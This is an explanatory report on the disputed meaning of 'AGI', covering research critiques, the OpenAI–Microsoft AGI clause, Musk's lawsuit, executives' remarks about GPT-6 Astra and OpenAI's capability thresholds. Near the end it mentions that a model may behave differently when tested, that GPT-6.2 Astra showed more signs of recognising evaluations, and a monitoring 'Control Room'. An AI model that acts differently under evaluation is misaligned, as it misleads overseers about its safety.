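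*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 coauthors, is about what researchers should aim for. It argues that a shared word hides disagreement about goals, and that a vague goal makes claims hard to refute because nobody has said what would count as failure. It also describes a "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a tool is for by calling it general. If a hospital asks for a system that catches dangerous drug combinations, with a stated limit on missed cases, it can check whether the system meets that requirement, but a request for general intelligence gives it nothing specific to check.

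They recommend pursuing many specific goals and letting a wider range of people choose them. They doubt that benchmarks like ARC do more good than harm, because the tests encourage companies to chase top scores. They admit they can't rule out that better definitions of AGI would solve these problems. But they think people mostly want the term because it seems to offer a single unifying goal, which conflicts with pursuing many. They also think the term now attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

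Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that "AGI" used to give listeners a rough idea of what was meant, but that different listeners now imagine completely different things. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a similar argument about Astra in Information Age. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if she is right about the definitions, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

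Chen and colleagues respond to the complaint about vagueness by arguing that a vague concept can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men clearly are. Similarly, they say, it is clear that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, so we can recognise it without an exact boundary.

This works well for baldness, where the cases differ mainly in one respect, but less well for AI systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. If a woman swims at Olympic speed but can't climb a flight of stairs, knowing who is clearly athletic and who clearly isn't doesn't tell us whether she is. We first have to decide which abilities the word requires, and this is what critics and defenders of AGI claims disagree about.

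### What each side makes of Astra's games

All sides can accept that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in games that were new to it.

Someone persuaded by Chen and colleagues can add this to Astra's abilities in mathematics, coding and language and conclude that the case for AGI has become stronger. That conclusion assumes that general intelligence consists of strong performance across enough fields.

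Marcus calls the result "great and impressive" but doesn't accept it as proof of AGI. He expects Astra to do best on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as games with a fixed goal. He assumes that general intelligence has to work in open-ended situations, which these games don't include.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a result like this shouldn't change how businesses or governments plan. They think AI matters through its effects on the world, which depend on how people build it into their work.

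These premises could also affect how people judge other results. If Astra played the same games again a month later and had to learn every one from the beginning, a critic who thinks general intelligence requires lasting learning would say that Astra had failed. Someone who accepts the definition in the *Nature* comment could accept that result and still call Astra AGI, by counting memory as one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows.

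## What legal and financial consequences did the AGI label carry?

From 2019 to April 2026, contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. These terms became known as the AGI clause. Depending on the year, a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's best technology, its exclusive position or its share of OpenAI's revenue.

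### Why a contract mentioned AGI at all

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, and within two years its founders were arguing about who would control AGI if they built it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists an email from September 2017 in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk, another co-founder, that the structure they were negotiating could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The research also needed far more money than donors were providing. By August 2018, OpenAI had a term sheet for private investors, in which it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

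In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft could sell products based on those technologies, but OpenAI kept AGI for itself.

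Someone then had to decide which technology counted as pre-AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost exactly the Charter's wording. In its public announcement of the deal, OpenAI had instead described AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level and master more fields than any one person. A system that outdid experts in law, chemistry and history might fit that description but not meet the contract's definition if it couldn't finish a job without supervision.

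### Four versions of the clause

| Date | Who decided | Test | What a declaration would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | Not published | Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its access to research and its share of revenue |
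| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), and the decision belonged to its board. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests a narrower loss, in which Microsoft kept the older systems but had no right to the new one. Even that could have been very costly, since few customers would pay for an old model once OpenAI was selling AGI.

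The definition gave the board little guidance. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure a system's economic performance before companies started using it, or while legal or ethical concerns slowed its use.

In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement used a financial test for AGI. In the passage Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion. The evidence is second-hand, because The Information was describing documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

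The figure was tied to a limit on how much investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm could earn. The test would be met when OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due, which protected Microsoft from losing its licence before OpenAI could pay it in full. That could have taken a long time, since Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

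In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would also lose its rights to the confidential research methods behind OpenAI's models, which would expire in 2030 in any case. But it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so a declaration no longer threatened its access to the technology itself.

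OpenAI didn't name the panel's members or publish a test. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but didn't say what it was. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the panel would have applied the 2019 wording, the profit figure or something else.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI didn't disclose the cap, but GeekWire cites a report by The Information that puts it at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue.

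The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or Microsoft's access to research. Willison inferred from the wording on technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported this reading in September when he told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

### Who gained from an early declaration?

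Before October 2025, OpenAI stood to gain from a lenient reading of "AGI" and Microsoft from a strict one. OODA Loop, summarizing press coverage, reports that OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that reaching such a benchmark was possible, and his company was pushing to remove the clause. Both men may have been sincere, but each also had a commercial reason for his view.

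OpenAI also had a strong reason to delay declaring AGI, because it needed Microsoft's money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company needed to reach a revenue target of $100 million in 2022 to keep Microsoft investing. If the board had declared AGI that year, it would have withheld OpenAI's most valuable technology from Microsoft while OpenAI was asking Microsoft for another $10 billion.

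OpenAI could threaten Microsoft's licence, but Microsoft also had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had supplied 85% of the money in the company's for-profit partnership by 2019. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to convert the partnership into a more conventional company and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it didn't do so by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In the October agreement, Microsoft accepted the new structure and received a stake of about 27% and lasting rights to the models. OpenAI gave up its sole power to decide when AGI had arrived.

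This reduced the conflict over the label but didn't remove it. OpenAI owed Microsoft $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue, and would have kept that share of future revenue if the panel had verified AGI. Because Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, about $540 million of each $2 billion would have belonged to it indirectly, leaving Microsoft about $1.46 billion worse off, ignoring taxes and other costs.

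The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI but couldn't issue one. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the published terms gave Microsoft no way to ask the panel to rule on it. Microsoft would have had little reason to ask, since a declaration would only have cost it money.

### Why no number made a neutral test

Basing the trigger on a benchmark score instead of someone's opinion would not necessarily have made it more reliable. If the contract had defined AGI as a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have passed in the Provider Adapter harness but not in the Standard one, so billions of dollars would have depended on how the software handled old messages.

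Agreeing on the harness in advance would have helped, but a developer could still have influenced the outcome. It could have trained its models on similar games if it stood to profit from passing, or delayed the test if passing would lose it money. The contract also defined AGI in terms of paid work, which the games don't test.

OpenAI controls much of what goes into its profit figure, though the figure looks more objective because accountants can check it. The 2018 term sheet said that the company was free to put all its cash flow into research and might never make a profit. Suppose a system brings in $30 billion a year and costs $20 billion to run. The remaining $10 billion a year would add up to $100 billion in ten years, but if OpenAI spent it all on research, its accounts would never show a profit.

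The reported wording avoids this problem because it requires only that OpenAI's systems have the *ability* to generate the profits. But that replaces an audited figure with a forecast, and each company could commission a forecast that suited it. Profits also depend on more than how general a system is. If a competitor halved its prices, OpenAI could meet the definition of AGI years later without any change in its technology, while a very popular but narrow product could help it meet the definition sooner.

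Independent experts could at least have judged the matter without a financial stake in the answer. But unless the contract gave them a more precise definition than the 2019 one, they would have had to choose between the competing ideas of AGI in the research literature. A panel that agreed with Chen and colleagues' comment in *Nature* might have verified a model that a panel chosen by Gary Marcus would have rejected.

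### Musk asks a court to decide

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in early 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he claimed that its close relationship with Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology free from corporate influence. He also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. If the court had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its right to a model it was already selling, even though OpenAI's board had not declared GPT-4 to be AGI.

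Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI". It cited Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. This was awkward for Microsoft, whose licence covered only pre-AGI technology. But the scientists had called GPT-4 incomplete, and Musk's claim was weak by most of the definitions in use. GPT-4 did not outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it 27 out of 100. Musk also had an interest in the outcome because he owned xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI.

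Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk sought up to $134 billion in damages and accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity to which he had given $38 million.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring the case and had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

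The jurors answered only questions about timing and, as the Daily Journal notes, never reached the allegation that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether GPT-4 or any later model is AGI. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026).

### The promise to help a rival

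OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better than even chance of success within two years. The aim is to avoid a race that leaves no time for safety precautions.

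The promise was still in the Charter in April 2026, when Willison found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. It is much weaker than the AGI clause was, because no contract partner can enforce it. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough, shared its values and was close to success. Even if a rival met all these conditions, OpenAI could go on competing if it expected to build AGI first. For example, it might give the rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years but expect to do so itself in one.

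The promise would probably lapse if OpenAI officially declared that it had built AGI, since no other project could then build it first. Brockman's personal view that AGI had arrived didn't have this effect, because OpenAI made no official declaration.

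## Why do developers decline to call their newest systems AGI?

Most developers do not officially call their newest systems AGI, although some of their executives come close. They have given three main reasons: the term has no agreed meaning, the systems still lack important abilities, and superintelligence is now the more interesting goal. Outsiders suspect other motives, such as fear of ridicule, lawsuits or regulation. OpenAI's leaders have said the most about the term and contradicted themselves the most, so their record is the best test of these explanations.

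### The Astra briefing

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He then predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", a remark that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* takes from Wired.

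When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied, without saying yes or no, that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Horne also quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

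Some reports made this sound firmer than it was. Franzen wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, but Brockman was giving his own opinion. "We're there" also leaves unclear which model reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

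Brockman called AGI a mission concept, which makes it a goal the company works towards, without a test for whether a system has reached it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system either meets that definition or doesn't, even if nobody can yet measure this well.

### What OpenAI put in writing

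On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls it "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model" but uses the term AGI only in the name of the ARC-AGI tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the same of the official documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document reporting the company's safety tests, covers subjects such as resistance to misuse, health advice, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

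Two and a half months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the next version in a similar tone, describing GPT-6.2 Astra as a "new frontier model for your hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, rates both models on three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) but has no category for AGI.

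The plain tone is at least partly deliberate. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, found the Astra announcement very matter-of-fact compared with those of OpenAI's competitors. He asked whether describing AI as a tool was marketing. Brockman answered that human judgement and control must last forever, and that this belief affects whether OpenAI talks about a model as a person or as a tool. He was explaining the tone but didn't say why the page left out AGI.

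### Sam Altman's changing answers

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Later that month, rumours spread on X that the company had already built it in secret. Altman replied that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told fans to cut their expectations "100x", according to Fortune (2025).

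When CNBC asked Sam Altman in August 2025 about GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched that week, he called AGI "not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’*, 2025). In December, he told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central.

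On 25 July 2026, Altman said on another podcast that we were already in the singularity. An article from the University of Sydney traces that idea to the writer Vernor Vinge, who defined it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds ours and starts improving itself too fast for people to predict. Then, in the week before the Astra launch, the Hindustan Times reported, Altman complained that AGI was badly defined and was at best "an irrelevant marketing term".

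Within 20 months, Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, that it hadn't built it, that it had built it, and that the word was of little use. His answers don't follow steady progress in the technology, since he said "we built AGIs" between two complaints about the term. He may still have changed his mind as the models improved.

### The other companies

In 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that AGI had arrived and was running on Nvidia's hardware. He never defined the term, and Forrester thought the claim sounded "more like marketing than measurement". Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to build AI, so Huang could make the claim without having to defend a particular Nvidia model.

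In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and said he preferred "powerful AI". He used that term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can complete tasks lasting days or weeks by itself.

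Google DeepMind still uses the term AGI but treats it as something yet to come. In September 2025, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI was probably five to ten years away. The company's researchers also used the term in their 2026 framework for measuring progress.

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce its own AGI milestone, and that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. Nine months later, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said it was working towards "humanist superintelligence".

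Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In a July 2025 letter he wrote instead about superintelligence, which he said was "now in sight".

These executives decline to use the label for different reasons. Amodei objects to the term, Hassabis thinks the technology isn't ready, and Nadella objects to developers judging themselves.

### Is the word too vague to use?

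The reason executives give most often is that the term is vague, and there is good evidence that it is. OpenAI has used more than one definition. The Next Web quotes the company as defining AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which differs from the Charter's test of paid work. A model could beat most people in most exams and still be unable to run a payroll department unattended.

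But a company can deal with a vague word by defining it. OpenAI could have announced whether Astra met the Charter's definition and published the evidence. Altman also had some meaning in mind in January 2025, or he couldn't have been sure that OpenAI had not built AGI. If vagueness were his main concern, he would have had at least as much reason to avoid saying that we are in the singularity.

Amodei's practice fits the explanation better because he replaced "AGI" with a description. The description is also imprecise, since people can argue about what makes a system "smarter" than a Nobel laureate. But someone who doubts that a system meets it can at least ask for specific evidence, such as a project the system completed alone over two weeks.

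### Do the systems still lack something?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said it was missing something important that AGI would need, such as the ability to keep learning after release. Hassabis said the same of current systems the following month, and added that a true AGI wouldn't make simple mistakes. This reason is easy to test by checking whether each new model has the missing ability.

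By September 2026, Brockman no longer treated continued learning as an obstacle. When Thompson suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, Brockman replied that the mechanism was a detail. He thought a system could store what it learns inside the model or in a scratchpad, as long as it could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He told Stratechery that written notes had worked "unreasonably" well.

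Notes can replace some kinds of learning but not others. If a saleswoman forgot everything each night, she could read in a notebook that a client dislikes phone calls, but the notebook couldn't easily make her a better negotiator. OpenAI has improved Astra's notes, so the gap may have narrowed, but Brockman has also adopted a more lenient standard than Altman used in 2025.

In an earlier interview, transcribed on Versolexis in April 2026 or before, Brockman expected AGI "within the next couple years". He said it would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are mixed evidence that it meets this standard. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 included credit for partly finished tasks, and it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Business Standard describes as a test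 of automating multi-step workflows. Test designers often choose hard tasks, so a model that scores 41.4% might still handle most office work, but the figures don't show that it can, and OpenAI did not offer them as proof of AGI.

### Has superintelligence become the goal?

In the interview where he said AGI had gone "whooshing by", Altman proposed moving on to superintelligence and defining it properly this time. He suggested that a system would qualify when it could do a better job than any person as US president, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

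That is a much higher standard than AGI, but it isn't much clearer. Economists and voters still disagree about which past presidents did a good job, and nobody could rerun the same four years to compare a president with a machine. The term "superintelligence" is also just as useful in advertising. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says in *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) that the rush to claim superintelligence reflects competition between companies more than technical breakthroughs.

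OpenAI's leaders have kept using the term AGI, which suggests that superintelligence hasn't replaced it as the company's goal. Altman still described OpenAI's mission in terms of AGI in 2026, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. He also told Stratechery that OpenAI wanted to build "one AGI", a single system for both home and work. Superintelligence gives executives something to promise next, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI declines to say officially whether it has reached AGI.

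### Fear of ridicule

If a company declares that its system is AGI, a widely shared video of the system failing a simple task, such as counting the chairs in a room, would give critics what looks like proof that the company was wrong. Altman's attempt to calm the rumours in January 2025 suggests that he worried about inflated expectations.

However, Brockman's remarks attracted mockery even without an official declaration. Gizmodo opened its report with a long joke about approaching the start of the first stages of the earliest version of AGI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, would hardly have closed a launch briefing as he did if the company's main concern had been avoiding ridicule. Fear of ridicule better explains why he called it a personal view, since the company can still say it never made the claim.

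Altman complained that the term isn't useful in the week of August 2025 when OpenAI was promoting GPT-5, and he called AGI a marketing term days before the company launched Astra. Both times, the word he was playing down could have helped him sell his own product. Gizmodo, which misdates the first remark to 2026, explains it more cynically, saying he needed to play down his competitors' progress, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well.

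### The contract and the courts

Until April 2026, OpenAI had reason to be careful about declaring AGI, because doing so could affect Microsoft's rights under the companies' contracts (Fortune, 2024). The amended deal removed the financial consequences, and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came 129 days later. The newsletter techtrenches.dev points to that interval and argues that money explains what OpenAI's leaders say.

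The timing is suggestive, but the contract is probably not the whole explanation. Altman said "we built AGIs" in December 2025, when a declaration could still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, so a casual remark evidently didn't count as a declaration under the contract. OpenAI still made no official declaration in September, after the trigger was gone, so the contract can explain only the official silence before April 2026. Brockman may have spoken in September simply because he had a new and much more capable model to talk about.

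Elon Musk's lawsuits created another risk for OpenAI. Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI (Fortune, 2024), and an official OpenAI statement calling a system AGI would have helped anyone trying to show that the company had sold AGI to Microsoft. As the 2026 trial reached closing arguments, Drew observed in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that the concept had been "ever-present" but that the two sides had avoided discussing it directly. The jury rejected Musk's case in May, but he said he would appeal, so in September the case still posed some risk to OpenAI, though less than before.

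OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over false statements of fact, and it is harder to prove that an opinion was false. This could explain why Brockman said "for me personally", but no OpenAI executive has given it as a reason.

### Would the word bring in the regulators?

A declaration of AGI might attract government attention, but it would not have triggered any of the main reviews that applied to Astra. The Next Web explains that a US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. The European Commission can evaluate a model already on the market if the developer's documents are inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alert.

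OpenAI also volunteered that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its own safety policy, which should worry governments far more than a disputed label. A company trying mainly to avoid regulation would have had more reason to keep quiet about that than to avoid the term AGI. Fear of regulation could still play some part, because politicians might respond to a declaration of AGI with new laws, but OpenAI's behaviour gives little support for this explanation.

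### The word also sells

OpenAI also has strong reasons to talk about AGI. By November 2025, it had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure, more than 100 times its reported annual revenue of about $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Brockman described the spending as a way of "completing the mission", which meant reaching AGI. At Stanford in 2024, Altman said he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million or $50 billion a year as long as it could pay its bills, because "we're making AGI".

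Few ordinary products could justify such spending. A customer choosing between two models may also prefer the one whose maker says it has opened a new era. Gizmodo connects the Astra remarks with OpenAI's planned share sale, in which the company reportedly hoped to be valued at more than $1 trillion.

These incentives may favour promising AGI over declaring it. A promise can justify years of spending before the results appear. After a declaration, investors could reasonably ask why a system that outperforms people at most paid work isn't earning much more. A personal remark by OpenAI's president avoids that question but still produces headlines, several of which attributed his view to the company. Axios's headline, for instance, attributed the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. The company therefore got much of the publicity of a declaration without having to defend one, although nobody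 has shown that it planned this.

### Thresholds in place of a label

OpenAI uses *capability thresholds* to decide what precautions a model needs. Each threshold describes a specific dangerous ability and the level at which the company must add safeguards. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

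GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which Axios describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models might have learned about older flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol 5.5%. Experts also found that Astra could break into hardened browsers when OpenAI's safeguards were off.

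OpenAI had already slowed the release in August to do more safety testing. It then made the public version refuse to write demonstration attacks, even for people testing their own software, and reserved the strongest abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

GPT-6.2 shows why separate ratings are useful. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to each rating.

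| Threshold | Models that reached it | Some of OpenAI's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Stricter refusals of risky requests |
| High, AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra only | Better-isolated research systems, and a central "Control Room" that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them |

The lighter model, Sol, reached the same level as Astra for cyberattacks but not for improving AI systems. OpenAI could therefore apply the same kind of restriction on hacking to both and take extra care with Astra inside its own laboratories. Calling either model AGI would not have helped its engineers choose these safeguards. An AGI could be poor at hacking, while a system useless at everything else could excel at it, so engineers have to decide whether to block requests for attacks based on hacking ability.

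The safeguards also have a drawback, as OpenAI admits that both GPT-6.2 models are less helpful than GPT-6 Astra with permitted security work. A company has a reason to accept that drawback when it can name the harm it is preventing.

Thresholds still require judgement. The 2025 framework set the High level for self-improvement at roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and two managers could easily disagree about whether a model had that effect. Tests can also mislead, because a model that behaves differently when tested could seem safer than it is. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting the High rating but points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

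Some of OpenAI's commitments are even less precise. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would stop making its models larger if its ability to monitor them fell "beyond a certain level", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Until OpenAI says what that level is, outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed it, just as they can't check whether a model has reached AGI.

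### Does avoiding the word avoid scrutiny?

Critics can argue that a company avoids difficult questions when it never officially calls its systems AGI. OpenAI raised money and recruited staff on the promise of building AGI for everyone's benefit. Until it says that AGI has arrived, it doesn't have to show that everyone is benefiting. Brockman's approach is especially convenient because OpenAI can tell a journalist who asks for evidence that Brockman was only giving his opinion.

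OpenAI's defenders can reply that the public learns more from the system cards than from the AGI label. Outside experts can test the claim that Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, whereas calling Astra AGI would start another argument about definitions. Critics also object when companies do claim AGI. Forrester quotes some who called the talk of AGI around Astra "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". A developer that leaves the verdict to others can fairly say it respects this objection.

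The reply works well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, though OpenAI still does most of the rating itself. The Next Web notes that neither the US nor the EU had to approve Astra, so OpenAI's own classification was the binding one. The reply works less well for employment. The Charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, but none of the three categories in the GPT-6.2 system card measures how many jobs a model could do, so a model that could replace most accountants would not trigger any safeguard by doing so.

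OpenAI has a test that bears on this question, GDPval. TechRepublic found it odd that the company left the test out of the Astra launch materials when Brockman was welcoming the AGI era. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as the test having become too easy. But OpenAI could publish Astra's results, or build a harder test of the same kind, without using the word AGI.
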